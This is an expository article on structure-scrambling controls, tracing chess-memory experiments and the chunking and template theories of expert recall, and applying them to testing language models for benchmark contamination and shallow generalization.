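# Structure-scrambling controls: telling memorized patterns from abstract competence in tests of AI

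## The random-position experiment and the inference drawn from it

A structure-scrambling control is a version of a test that removes familiar structure but keeps the task and its rules the same. Familiar structure means arrangements that a solver has seen often enough to recognise, such as a standard opening position in chess or a well-known puzzle. If the solver scores much lower on the scrambled version than on the original, testers take this as a sign that the solver relied on remembered patterns. The method comes from experiments on the memory of chess masters, and researchers now use it on AI systems, mainly language models.

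A test score alone doesn't show how the solver reached the answers. A pupil who writes 56 under 7 × 8 gets the same mark whether they worked it out or knew it by heart. An answer known by heart is an example of a memorized pattern, a stored arrangement that the solver recognises and uses, along with any response attached to it. Abstract competence is the ability to apply a task's rules or relations to any items. Both can produce a perfect score on familiar items, but they lead to different results on unfamiliar ones, where people usually want a test to predict performance.

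### De Groot's recall task

The task behind the method comes from Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and international chess player. In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978; first published in Dutch in 1946), he tried to explain why masters choose better moves than weaker players. He asked players to think aloud over unfamiliar positions and found that masters did not calculate more deeply than the others. He suspected that experience made the difference, and that its effect should show within seconds of a player's first look at a position.

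In 1944 de Groot tested this on four players: Max Euwe, a former world champion; himself, a weak master; an expert and former champion of Utrecht; and a weaker club player. A colleague picked 16 positions from obscure master games. Each player saw a position for between 2 and 15 seconds, took about half a minute to collect his thoughts, and then reconstructed it from memory. Players earned one point for each correctly placed piece, lost points for errors, and earned small bonuses for remembering the pieces' relative positions. Over the 14 positions de Groot counted, he and Euwe each earned 93% of the possible points, the expert 68% and the club player 51%, although the two weaker players sometimes had slightly longer to look.

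A mistake in setting up one position suggests how the stronger players remembered positions. The experimenter had put a black pawn where a bishop belonged. De Groot, who was the subject, recalled nearly everything correctly and then looked for the missing bishop, reasoning that Black could not be a piece down in a serious game. He ruled out one square after another by recalling which moves had been possible. He was reconstructing the board from his knowledge of how games normally go as well as from his memory of what he had seen.

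These results fit the idea that experience matters, but they could also mean, more simply, that strong players have good memories in general. De Groot's figures cannot separate the two explanations because he showed his players only positions from real games. Separate evidence came from a 1927 Russian study, described in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996), that gave top masters a battery of psychological tests, including one of visual memory. The masters beat the control subjects only when the material came from chess. A more direct check would use the same board and pieces but scramble their arrangement.

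### Chase and Simon's random boards

De Groot and his colleagues had also tried random boards, but nobody had published the results in detail when the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University repeated the work. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), they tested a master, a strong amateur (Class A in the American rating system) and a beginner. They took positions from games between advanced players, some from the middle game with 24 to 26 pieces and others from the endgame with 12 to 15. They made random positions by rearranging the pieces from some real positions on squares chosen at random.

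In the memory task, two boards stood side by side with a partition between them. The experimenter removed the partition for five seconds and put it back, and the player then took as long as he liked to set up what he could remember on the empty board. If he made any mistake, the experimenter cleared the board and the player tried the same position again. This continued until the reconstruction was perfect, except with the random positions, which proved too hard to reconstruct perfectly. Each player attempted five middle games, five endgames and four random positions, two of which were made from middle games.

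The table gives the average number of pieces each player placed correctly after the first look. Gobet and Simon later read the figures for random positions off the published graph.

| Player | Middle games | Endgames | Random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | about 16 | about 8 | 2.0 |
| Class A player | about 8 | about 7 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | about 4 | about 4 | 3.0 |

Recall rose with playing strength on game positions but was unrelated to it on random positions, where all three players did worse than the beginner had done on game positions. Chase and Simon concluded that the master had an ordinary short-term memory and a large store of familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, each of which he could hold as a single item.

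The master's lead over the beginner also shrank when there was less structure to recognise, from about twelve pieces in middle games to about four in endgames, which Chase and Simon describe as less structured. The master complained about positions that looked "unreasonable" or came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. When the three players saw nine new positions from a book of chess puzzles, none in mid-exchange, they correctly placed 81%, 49% and 33% of the pieces, up from 62%, 34% and 18%.

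The master recognised the actual game behind four of those nine positions, always within a second. Recognising the game barely helped him, since he placed 83% of the pieces in those positions and 79% in the others. So the patterns he relied on were smaller than a whole position and appeared in games he had never seen. A test can therefore be full of familiar structure even when every item is new to the solver.

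### Why the fall alone is not enough

Everyone's score fell on the random boards, but a fall alone could simply mean that random boards are harder to remember. Players can guess at a real position in a way they can't at a random one. Chase and Simon cite de Groot's finding that a player can place more than 44% of the pieces correctly just by setting up a typical position from master games. If Chase and Simon had tested only the master, they could not have told how much of his loss came from losing familiar patterns and how much from the material being harder.

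The telling result is that the skilled player lost far more than the unskilled one. This is the skill-by-structure interaction: the effect of scrambling depends on the skill of the person tested. Suppose a player's fall is the sum of two parts, P for the patterns he can no longer use and H for the extra difficulty of random boards, and suppose H is the same for everyone. Then

fall of master − fall of beginner = (P of master + H) − (P of beginner + H) = P of master − P of beginner.

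The general difficulty cancels out. With the figures above, the master fell by 14 pieces and the beginner by 1, a difference of 13.

H may not be the same for everyone, because a beginner who places four pieces has only four to lose. Extra difficulty might instead reduce every player's score by the same proportion. The beginner lost a quarter of his score. At that rate the master would have dropped from 16 pieces to 12, but he placed only 2. General difficulty therefore doesn't explain the result under either assumption.

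The experiment's main weakness is its small size, with one player at each level and four random positions per player. Gobet and Simon later combined 13 such experiments and found that players rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, recalled about five more pieces on game positions and about one more on random ones. Stronger players therefore keep a small advantage on random boards, but the interaction between skill and type of position is well supported.

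### What a language model has already seen

Chase and Simon could assume that a master had seen far more chess than a beginner. Evaluators of language models can seldom be as sure of what a model has seen. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the public web. Its developers then train it further on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and on tasks where it earns a reward for success. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists where this material comes from: public sources, licensed collections, records of how people use the developer's products, text that people write for the purpose, and text that other models generate. Test questions can enter the training data through any of these sources. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's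 training data.

Most evaluators cannot check for it because they cannot see the training data. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, and the average was about 41 out of 100. Training data was among the topics the companies disclosed least about, and none of them adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used. Companies that let anyone download their models do not necessarily disclose more. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all do so, and their average score was 30.

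Finding test items in training data is difficult even with access to the data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. In one of the training sets, they found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the developers had reported results. The developers have since corrected this. For every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, they found at least one "semantic duplicate", an item worded differently that teaches the solution to the same problem. Developers run filters to remove test items from training data, but no single method that Spiesberger and colleagues tried caught more than 6.5% of these duplicates. A scrambling control uses only the model's answers, so it doesn't require access to the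 training data.

### The four premises

The step from a lower score to a claim about memorized patterns rests on four premises. Each can fail in quite ordinary ways.

1. *Removal.* The familiar structure is gone from the scrambled version. (A teacher reprints last year's exam with the questions in a new order. Every question is still there, and a pupil who learned the answers by heart gets full marks.)
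2. *Preservation.* The scrambled version sets the same task under the same rules. (Shuffle the sentences of a story in a reading test, and the pupil has to put a text together before there is anything to understand.)
3. *Equal difficulty.* A competent solver would find both versions equally hard. (The rules for 17 × 38 are the rules for 20 × 30, but people who understand multiplication perfectly well make more mistakes with the first.)
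4. *Measurement.* The score reflects the competence in question. (A driving school that grades learners on drawing road signs from memory could swap in invented signs and watch the grades drop. It would still know next to nothing about their driving.)

*Conclusion:* the fall in score shows how far the solver relied on memorized patterns instead of abstract competence.

The tester's error depends on which premise fails. If removal fails, the score stays high and the tester credits the solver with too much abstract competence. If preservation or equal difficulty fails, the score usually drops for reasons unrelated to memory, so the solver seems to rely on memorization more than it does. If measurement fails, the drop may be real but reflect some other ability.

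Chase and Simon compared solvers of different skill, so their inference needs only a weaker form of the third premise. One version can be harder than the other, as long as the extra difficulty affects skilled and unskilled solvers alike. A tester who gives a single model an original test and a scrambled one has no beginner to compare it with, and so must assume that the two versions are equally hard.

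Applying the method to AI goes furthest beyond the original experiment in the fourth premise. Chase and Simon measured recall and drew a conclusion about memory. The recall task didn't require anyone to find a move, so the fact that the master recalled two pieces from a random board is no evidence that he would have played badly from that position.

### Patterns with variables

Memorization and abstraction are two ends of a range. A child who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 has learned a pattern with no variables. A child can also memorize the rule "to multiply a whole number by ten, write a zero after it" and apply it on sight, but this rule has a variable and works for every whole number, though not for 2.5. Long multiplication covers far more cases, and many people carry it out as a memorized routine.

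The master's chess patterns also varied along this range. Most of his chunks were stock formations such as chains of pawns or a castled king with its defenders. Chase and Simon also looked at 18 strong attacks in the positions he had seen, and in 11 of them he had grouped at least two of the attacking pieces together. The pieces in such a group were usually linked by their convergence on the enemy king, whether or not they stood next to one another. Chase and Simon judged these chunks more abstract than the others, though still stereotyped.

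Something similar happens in language models. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on copies of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the untrained half, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. But its accuracy on TrueDetective, a different set of mystery stories, stayed flat. They call this "shallow generalization", meaning that the gain reaches new items from the same test but not related tests. The flat result is weak evidence, since Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, and a model that close to chance might not show a modest improvement. On the programming exercises, training on exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the copied half and 9 on the other, which looks like a mixture of remembered answers and something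 more general.

A solver of this middle kind can pass one scrambling control and fail another. If it has learned a puzzle as a pattern with slots for names and numbers, its score will hold when those are replaced and fall only when the tester changes a part that the pattern keeps fixed.

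## How chunks and templates produce expert recall

To explain the chess results, psychologists wrote computer programs that learn patterns from thousands of real games and then take the same recall test as de Groot's players. Some of these patterns have slots for details that vary. The programs are based on chunking theory, which Chase and Simon proposed alongside their experiments, and template theory, which Fernand Gobet and Simon later developed from it.

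### Chunking theory

The theory starts from Chase and Simon's conclusion that a master has an ordinary short-term memory, the store for what a person has in mind at a given moment. They assumed it holds about seven items. If each item points to a chunk in long-term memory, seven chunks of four pieces would be enough for a whole middle-game position.

This works only if the master can find the right chunk among many within a second or two. Chase and Simon based their explanation of this search on EPAM, a program that Simon and Edward Feigenbaum had used to model verbal learning. EPAM's memory is a discrimination net, a tree of nodes that works like the keys botanists use to identify plants. A pattern enters at the top, and a test at each node sends it down a branch until no test applies. The node where it stops holds an "image", an internal description of the chunk.

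The net grows in two ways. If the image fits the pattern but leaves part of it out, the program adds the missing detail to the image, a process called familiarization. If the image and the pattern conflict, the program adds a new branch and a new node below the old one, a process called discrimination. Creating a node takes about eight seconds, an estimate from experiments on verbal learning.

In 1973 Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a chess program along these lines and extrapolated from its scores that top players need between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. Gobet (1998) reports in *Expert Memory* that Simon and Chase compared this range with a competent English speaker's vocabulary, and thought that learning so many patterns would take at least ten years. Chunks also help in play. The player recognises a chunk that suggests a move, imagines making the move, and then recognises chunks in the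 imagined position that suggest what might follow.

### A castled king in the net

Gobet and Simon give the most detailed description of the net at work in *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, where they explain how their program CHREST learns and recalls positions. Their example of a chunk has a white king on g2, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g3 and h4. (The letter gives the column, counted from White's left, and the number gives the row, counted from White's side.) This is a typical shelter for a king that has castled and then stepped forward.

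Suppose CHREST points its simulated eye at g2. It takes in all squares up to two steps away, which covers all five pieces, and lists the pieces in a set order: king g2, rook e1, pawn f2, pawn g3, pawn h4. Each test in its net checks which item comes next on the list. Suppose the net is still small, with one branch from the top to a node for "king g2" and another from there to a node for "rook e1". There are no further tests, so the pattern stops at this second node, whose image contains the king, the rook and the pawn on f2. The image fits but lacks the pawns on g3 and h4, so CHREST adds them by familiarization, which takes about two seconds.

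In another game, the last pawn stands on h2 instead of h4. The pattern goes down the same two branches and reaches the same node, but the pawn's position conflicts with the node's image. Given eight seconds, CHREST creates a new node below this one for the version with the pawn on h2.

In a recall task, CHREST needs only 50 milliseconds to put a pointer to the node into short-term memory. When it rebuilds the board, the node's image supplies all five pieces, although the tests checked only two. If the last pawn was on h3 this time, CHREST still recognises the familiar pattern and places the pawn on h4, because a five-second look is too short to create a new node. Gobet and Simon identify this as the main reason the program puts pieces on wrong squares.

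When the same five pieces are scattered over the board, the master can no longer see them all in one glance, and a list that begins with "king b6" may match nothing beyond its first item. Each pointer in the master's short-term memory then stands for one or two pieces instead of five, so the same number of pointers covers much less of the board.

### Finding the edges of a chunk

Chase and Simon could not observe chunks directly, so they inferred them from the pauses between placements. In a second task, players copied a position that stayed in view, but they could not look at both boards at once. Chase and Simon assumed that the pieces a player placed between two glances at the original formed a chunk. The timing of placements in this task resembled the timing in recall, and they counted two pieces as part of the same chunk if a player placed them less than two seconds apart.

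Using pauses to mark the boundaries between chunks agrees with other evidence. Pieces within a chunk are much more likely to attack or defend each other, stand close together, or share a colour or type than pieces on either side of a pause. The psychologist Michelene Chi asked players to circle the pieces that they felt belonged together. When the players rebuilt the position, they took about 1.5 seconds between pieces within a circle and about 3 seconds between pieces from different circles.

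The chunk sizes Chase and Simon measured were less reliable. Their chunks seldom had more than four or five pieces, and their players sometimes placed seven or more chunks. But a hand can hold only about half a dozen chess pieces, so a player who paused to pick up more would seem to have finished a chunk. When Gobet and Simon repeated the experiment on a computer screen, in *Expert Chess Memory*, the two-second boundary held up but the masters' chunks were much larger. In *Chunks in expert memory*, Gobet and Clarkson gave the same twelve people both versions of the task. On the screen, masters placed chunks of up to 15 pieces. In most cases nobody placed more than three chunks, well below the seven Chase and Simon had assumed.

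### Why the theory needed templates

Two other findings did not fit, the first being that masters store positions too quickly. If five seconds allow them only to load pointers into short-term memory, any demanding task straight afterwards should erase the position. In 1976 Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before recall and gave some of them other work during the wait. Their recall dropped by only 6 to 8%. Even looking for the best move in a different position did not significantly reduce recall.

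Most players can also recall four or five boards shown in a row with reasonable accuracy. One player, whom Gobet and Simon trained in a memory technique, managed nine, placing as many as 160 pieces correctly. This player saw each board for eight seconds, long enough to create one new chunk.

The other problem was that masters describe positions in much broader terms than groups of four pawns. They name the opening that a position probably came from, or explain what each side is trying to do. The psychologist Dennis Holding had raised both objections. In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) accepted them but rejected most of his other criticisms, and they used template theory to address both problems.

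### How a template works

A template is a large chunk with a fixed core and slots that the player can fill quickly with new details. CHREST turns a chunk into a template when the chunk contains at least five elements and more than three of the nodes below it share information, such as a type of piece, a square or a smaller chunk.

The castled-king chunk has five pieces, so it is large enough to have slots. Suppose CHREST has since learned four nodes below it, each of which includes a white knight, on f3, f1, e3 or g4. Because the four nodes share a type of piece, CHREST gives the chunk a slot for a white knight. The next time it encounters this king position with a knight on h2, it writes "h2" into the slot in 250 milliseconds instead of taking eight seconds to learn a new node.

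Gobet and Simon print one of the templates that CHREST learned. Its core fixes 13 pieces, and it has 13 slots, seven for squares and six for types of piece. CHREST has filled five of the slots: the white king on g1, a rook on e1, a bishop on f1, a black knight on d7 and a black pawn on b7. Filling them took 1.25 seconds, and one pointer now stands for 18 pieces. Templates like this let CHREST closely match the recall of strong players with a short-term memory of only three chunks. They also explain how masters remember several boards, since they need to keep only one template for each.

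To test the program, Gobet and Simon showed 20 players game positions and random positions for between 1 and 60 seconds. Masters recalled an estimated 71% of the pieces in game positions after one second, and Class A players 25%, based on curves fitted to the results. Gobet and Simon then ran CHREST with nets of 500, 10,000 and 300,000 nodes on positions that it had not learned from. With its largest net, CHREST placed 84% of the pieces after a simulated ten seconds, while the human masters averaged 92%. CHREST's score fell to 64.5% when Gobet and Simon switched off access to the slots.

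Some of this agreement comes from the way Gobet and Simon set up the test. They chose the three net sizes to give roughly the recall of Class A players, experts and masters after five seconds, so a match at five seconds is weak evidence for the model. The other viewing times provide better evidence, because Gobet and Simon took the program's learning speeds from earlier work and did not adjust them to these players. The fit is weakest for masters. CHREST recalls less than they do, yet its largest chunk averages about 20 pieces, compared with 14.5 for the masters.

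### Between rote and rule

The core of a template is memorized as particular pieces on particular squares. The slots are variables that let a player deal with positions nobody has reached before, but they are much narrower than the variables in a general rule. A slot for a white knight accepts only the location of a white knight, and the player can use it only after recognising the core. If a scramble breaks up the core, the player can't use the slots either, even for details the slots could have held.

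Human expertise also combines memorized patterns with abstract competence. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, chess players recalled positions and solved problems from their own area of specialisation about as well as players one standard deviation stronger overall. Outside that area, they considered more alternatives and followed each less far. Their skill depended heavily on what they had studied, but it was not a list of stored answers, because they could still play outside their area.

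Some chess patterns are more abstract than anything in CHREST. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* shows two boards with no obvious resemblance. Experts may notice that both contain a "bad bishop", a bishop stuck behind pawns on squares of its own colour. CHREST tests only which pieces stand on which squares, so it cannot group these boards. Gobet and Simon presume that human players also test for things like threats and plans.

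A tester therefore needs to know both whether a solver has memorized a task and how much of a pattern must be present for the solver to recognise it.

### Rival explanations

Holding thought that chunking theory made chess knowledge too specific. In his own theory, SEEK (search, evaluation and knowledge), masters look further ahead, judge the resulting positions better and know more about chess in general. They remember the gist of a position as a set of differences from a familiar prototype, and they store much of their knowledge in words. He argued that about 2,500 patterns would be enough if the same pattern could serve anywhere on the board and for either colour.

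SEEK easily explains why masters describe positions in broad terms. It also fits a 1979 experiment by David Lane and Lynn Robertson. They asked some players to judge which side had the better position and find the best move, and others to count the pieces on white and black squares. The first group remembered the position better, but the difference disappeared when players knew a recall test was coming. Chunking theory can also explain this result, since the task affects which chunks a player notices.

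Other results count against SEEK. Tasks that occupy verbal memory hardly affect the recall of chess positions, while a task that occupied visual and spatial memory cut it by more than two thirds. Charness retested one player after nine years, during which his rating rose from about 1,600 to over 2,400. The player chose moves faster but didn't search through more of them. That is only one player, and other studies found that stronger players do search slightly deeper. The bigger problem is that Holding never described how his prototypes form or how a player finds one within a second. He was also wrong to claim that chunking theory left out search, because Chase and Simon's master keeps recognising patterns in the positions he imagines.

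In 1995, Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed a different theory, called long-term working memory, in which experts in many fields can store information directly in long-term memory. The theory grew out of research on people who had trained themselves to memorize up to 100 digits read out at one per second. These people had prepared a retrieval structure, a fixed set of mental locations to which they could attach new items. In chess, the locations would be the 64 squares of a mental board, and players would also link what they see to more general knowledge.

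The best evidence comes from a player who memorized a 40-move game without seeing a board. When the experimenters named a square, he said what stood there in about two seconds and was right more than 95% of the time. With two positions in memory, he answered in about one second when the questions stayed on one board and in about two when they alternated. Ericsson and his colleague James Staszewski concluded that he had a single mental board and could load only one position at a time. Gobet replies that switching between two templates would produce the same delay, and that the experiment did not include random positions, which might have shown which explanation was right.

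Gobet, whose own theory competes with Ericsson and Kintsch's, finds two ways to read theirs. If players store each piece on its own mental square, they must spend only about 160 milliseconds per piece to take in a full board in five seconds, although other experts need at least a second per item. They should also remember random boards very well. If players mainly store whole patterns, the theory fits the data better, but recognition explains most of the recall and the mental board adds little. Ericsson and Kintsch gave no storage times that would decide between the two readings. Delaney (2018) discusses shortcomings in both theories and asks for models of long-term working memory whose predictions are precise enough to compare with those of template theory.

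Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang argued in 1998 that psychologists should study the structure of the material before they theorise about memory. Their constraint attunement hypothesis concerns goal-relevant constraints, relationships that matter for the purpose of an activity and limit what is likely to occur. In the statement that Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, reproduce, "the more constraint available, the greater the expertise advantage can be", provided that the experts attend to it. For chess they propose five levels:

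- *Board*: the number and types of pieces, such as no more than 16 of one colour.
- *Paths*: the ways in which the rules allow pieces to move.
- *Tactics*: effective ways of using moves to carry out a strategy.
- *Strategies*: the plans that players follow in order to win.
- *Purpose*: the aim of the game, which limits the strategies worth choosing.

A master who sees that White is attacking on one side of the board can rule out other plans and expect White's pieces to gather on a certain column. This leaves fewer arrangements to choose from when rebuilding the position. De Groot did something similar when he searched for the missing bishop by working out which moves had been possible.

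Vicente and Wang's hypothesis relates the structure of the material to the size of the expert's advantage but does not describe any mental process. Simon and Gobet (2000), in *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall*, object that it therefore cannot explain why masters remember so little of a random board after a short look, since that depends on the limits of memory. They add that de Groot's work already contained the central idea, that experts learn what matters for their goals. Vicente and Wang presented their hypothesis as a step towards theories of mental processes. It is useful for designing a scrambling control because it draws attention to which kinds of structure a scramble removes.

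### What the theories predict for scrambled boards

All five theories can explain why masters remember positions from real games, so recall of those positions does little to show which theory is right. Scrambled boards distinguish the theories better, because they disagree about what a master can still use. Ordinary random positions, like Chase and Simon's, keep the pieces from a real game but shuffle their locations. In a truly random position, the choice of pieces is random too, so there may be three white bishops and no black king. An experimenter can also keep an arrangement of pieces intact but mirror it or move it to another part of the board.

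Template theory predicts a small advantage for masters even on truly random boards, because familiar groups of two or three pieces sometimes arise by chance and masters know more of them. Vicente and Wang expect a small advantage on ordinary random boards, where it still helps to know which pieces usually remain after 20 moves, but none on truly random ones. The table lists the main predictions. Those for SEEK and long-term working memory on truly random boards, and for constraint attunement on mirrored or moved positions, are inferences from each theory's general claims.

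| Theory | Ordinary random position: master's advantage | Truly random position: master's advantage | Mirrored or moved arrangement: master's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking theory | Small, from chance chunks | Small, from chance chunks | Falls, because chunks include exact squares |
| Template theory | Small, from chance chunks; templates almost never match | Small, from chance chunks | Falls, because chunks and cores include exact squares |
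| SEEK | None, because no prototype fits | None | Stays the same |
| Long-term working memory, storing single pieces | Large | Large | Stays the same |
| Long-term working memory, storing patterns | Small | Small | Falls if the patterns include exact squares |
| Constraint attunement | Small, from knowing which pieces usually remain | None | Falls only as far as goal-relevant relationships disappear |

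## Whether scrambling removes all familiar structure

Chunking theory predicts that chess experts keep a small advantage on random boards, because some familiar groups of pieces arise by chance. For more than twenty years, psychologists thought experts lost their whole advantage on random material, because Chase and Simon's master recalled fewer pieces from random boards than their beginner did. Textbooks repeated this claim. If that were true, shuffling the pieces would destroy everything familiar that an expert could use, and the removal premise would hold. But Simon and Gobet later pointed out that the original data contained a sign of familiar groups. The pieces that players grouped together on random boards had more than the usual number of chess relations between them, as they did on real boards.

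Leftovers of this kind are residual structure, familiar structure that survives a scramble either by chance or because the scramble never touched it.

### The lead that masters keep

Gobet and Simon provided the first good evidence that masters keep a small lead on random positions by combining 13 experiments. They included only experiments that showed each position for ten seconds or less, used at least 20 pieces on average and placed them by a properly random procedure. The strongest players recalled more than the weakest in 12 of the 13. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, which had three players. If skill made no difference and each group were equally likely to recall more, the strongest players would lead in at least 12 of 13 experiments less than 0.2% of the time.

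The lead in those 12 experiments ranged from half a piece to five pieces. Most of the experiments had too few players for a lead of about one piece per 400 rating points to be statistically significant on its own, which probably explains why researchers overlooked it.

Masters' advantage does not seem to come from guessing more often or guessing better. In one of Gobet and Simon's experiments, where players saw random boards for five seconds, masters put an average of 1.0 pieces on wrong squares, experts 3.1 and Class A players 3.4. These differences were not significant, but more guessing should produce more errors, and masters made the fewest. R. W. Jongman had found in 1968 that strong players were no better than weak ones at guessing where pieces usually stand in real games.

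### Beyond chess

In *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) looked for the same effect in other fields. They collected studies from 1973 to 2015 in which people with more and less expertise tried to recall shuffled material: lines of computer code in random order, shuffled notes on a stave, impossible routes on a climbing wall, street names in no sensible sequence. Experts recalled more in 49 of 55 experiments. The studies gave enough detail to calculate a correlation between expertise and recall for 28 groups of participants, 903 people in all. The correlation averaged .41 (95% confidence interval .29 to .51), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

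That average is probably too high. Small studies with weak results seem to be missing from the literature, and when Sala and Gobet estimated what those studies would have added, the correlation fell to .29. The average correlation also varied by field. It was .69 for music, .42 for games and .36 for programming. The averages for sports (.30) and for a mixed group that included taxi drivers and chemists (.24) were not statistically significant, though each rests on only three samples.

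Sala and Gobet suspect that music stands out because the scramble was weak. In most of the music experiments, people saw five notes, each in one of nine places on the stave. That allows 59,049 sequences, and a trained musician has already seen many of the short runs within them. In chess, there are about 4 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose 25 of the 64 squares, without counting the ways to arrange the pieces on them.

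The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Four of the five music samples come from one researcher and have eight or ten people each. Weak scrambling should also have produced a high correlation in programming, since all six programming studies shuffled the order of the lines but left each line intact. But the two fields are hard to compare, because programmers had up to ten minutes to study the material, while musicians had a couple of seconds at most in the experiments that reported a time.

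### Where the lead could come from

One of the three causes Gobet and Simon considered is the chance chunks of chunking theory and template theory. A rough calculation shows why a large store of patterns would help. A master game has about six white pawns left after 20 moves. If these are scattered at random over the 64 squares, the probability that two particular squares, such as f2 and g2, both receive one is 6/64 × 5/63, or about 1 in 134. A player who knows 134 such pairs will meet an average of one per board, while a player who knows 27 will meet about one every five boards. In Gobet and Simon's simulations, recall of random positions rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks, so each doubling of the store added about the same amount.

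Another possible cause is that strong players have strategies for coping with strange positions, since these sometimes arise in their own games. Gobet and Simon knew of no evidence for this in 1996.

The remaining candidate is better knowledge of the board. Pertti Saariluoma had found that masters are better than novices at telling whether a named square, such as e4, is white or black. A master may also know at once that a1 and c2 are a knight's move apart, and use this to remember a white pawn on a1 and a black pawn on c2. Nobody can have learned that pair from play, because the rules never allow a pawn on a1. This knowledge applies to any pieces, so it is closer to abstract competence than to a memorized pattern.

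### Vicente and Wang's objection

Vicente and Wang saw a fourth possibility, that masters benefit from knowing the usual mix of pieces, since ordinary random positions keep the mix found in master games. Suppose four out of five such games have exactly one queen of each colour after 20 moves. A master who knows this has a little less to remember, even if no two pieces on the board form a familiar group.

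To distinguish this explanation from chance chunks, they proposed a test on truly random boards, where both the pieces and their positions are drawn at random. They expected the lead to disappear on these boards.

Only the complete disappearance of the lead would have settled the matter in their favour, because changing the mix of pieces also makes familiar groups rarer. With 25 pieces drawn equally from the 12 kinds, a board has about two white pawns instead of six, and the probability of white pawns on both f2 and g2 drops from 1 in 134 to about 1 in 970. Chunks made mostly of pawns would seldom appear, so template theory is also consistent with a smaller lead on truly random boards.

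### The test on truly random boards

Gobet and Waters ran the test with 36 active players: 7 grandmasters, 12 masters and experts, 10 moderate to strong club players and 7 weak club players. They took 25 positions from master games, with 25 pieces on average, and for each player assigned five positions to each of five types. One type was left unchanged and another became ordinary random positions. In the other three, a program replaced one third, two thirds or all of the pieces. For each replacement, it picked a random empty square and then one of the 12 kinds of piece with equal probability. The fully randomized boards broke basic regularities of chess. One had five white queens, and none of the five boards had exactly one king of each colour.

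Each board appeared on a computer screen for five seconds. The screen then went blank for two seconds, after which the player rebuilt the board with a mouse, with no time limit. The scrambled boards came first, in mixed order, and the game positions came last. Masters tend to dislike recalling random boards, so Gobet and Waters paid all the players and offered a prize for the best result at each skill level.

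They also gave the test to CHREST, the program that recalls positions by recognising stored chunks and templates, using 500 positions of each type. They picked the four versions of the program whose recall of game positions came closest to that of the four groups of players and adjusted nothing else, so only the scores on scrambled boards are real predictions.

The players recalled these percentages of the pieces:

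| Group | Game positions | Ordinary random | Truly random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 83.7 | 18.3 | 14.8 |
| Masters and experts | 61.3 | 17.0 | 16.3 |
| Moderate to strong club players | 55.1 | 14.1 | 13.7 |
| Weak club players | 40.1 | 12.3 | 12.0 |

Stronger players did slightly better even on truly random boards, with a correlation of .34 between rating and recall. Grandmasters, however, recalled slightly less on these boards than masters and experts. Age may partly explain this, since the grandmasters were the oldest group and recall of random boards fell by about 2.6 percentage points per decade of age.

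The next table shows the effect of skill on recall, measured as the percentage-point gain for every 100 points on the British rating scale, which is about the gap between an average club player and a grandmaster. The figures for players take account of age and visual memory.

| Type of position | CHREST | Players |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 33.1 | 35 |
| One third randomized | 21.6 | 11 |
| Two thirds randomized | 7.7 | 6.3 |
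| Ordinary random | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Truly random | 6.1 | 5.2 |

The gain of 5.2 points on truly random boards is worth about one and a quarter pieces. It is small but statistically significant, and contradicts Vicente and Wang's prediction of no effect. Their hypothesis did correctly predict the order of the gains, with skill giving a larger advantage on more constrained boards. But the gains on ordinary random and truly random boards did not differ reliably, so there is no sign that knowing the usual piece counts helps masters much. A sample of only 36 players could be too small to detect a modest benefit.

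These figures also help interpret Sala and Gobet's average correlation of .41. The correlation between rating and recall only halved, from .68 for game positions to .34 for truly random ones, while the gain in recall from 100 rating points fell to about a seventh. A correlation measures how consistently recall rises with skill, so it can be fairly high even when stronger players recall only one more piece.

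CHREST's largest error was on boards with one third of the pieces randomized, where it predicted that grandmasters would recall 53% of the pieces and they recalled 28%. Some players said afterwards that on the strange boards they had looked at only one part, such as the first row, and tried to remember the pieces there. When Gobet and Waters made CHREST look at only two rows, its scores on scrambled boards fell and its effect of skill came closer to that of the players. Nobody systematically recorded which players used this strategy. If the strategy explains the error, coping strategies reduced the masters' lead on boards where much of the familiar structure was still intact.

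### Checks on other explanations

A correlation as small as .34 could easily come from something other than knowledge of chess patterns, and Gobet and Waters tested several candidates.

Visual memory, motivation and skill with the mouse do not appear to explain why stronger players recalled scrambled boards better. All the players took a standard test of memory for shapes, and their scores were unrelated to their chess ratings and to their recall of truly random boards. Stronger players reported trying no harder on the scrambled boards than weaker players did and, if anything, found them less interesting and more irritating. They were also no more skilled with the mouse.

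Guessing did not explain the result either. The number of wrongly placed pieces barely correlated with rating (.03). Gobet and Waters calculated that a player who put down 32 pieces blindly on a truly random board would get about one right. The seven players who guessed heavily recalled slightly less than the others. Players may still have made informed guesses, since one grandmaster said after a trial that he didn't know what had been on the board but was sure there had been no knight.

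These checks leave two other explanations possible. Masters may identify the symbols for the pieces faster, leaving them more time for everything else. Experts in general may also have better working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. Sala and Gobet doubt that better working memory explains the whole effect, because the experts in many of their studies were older than the novices and working memory declines with age.

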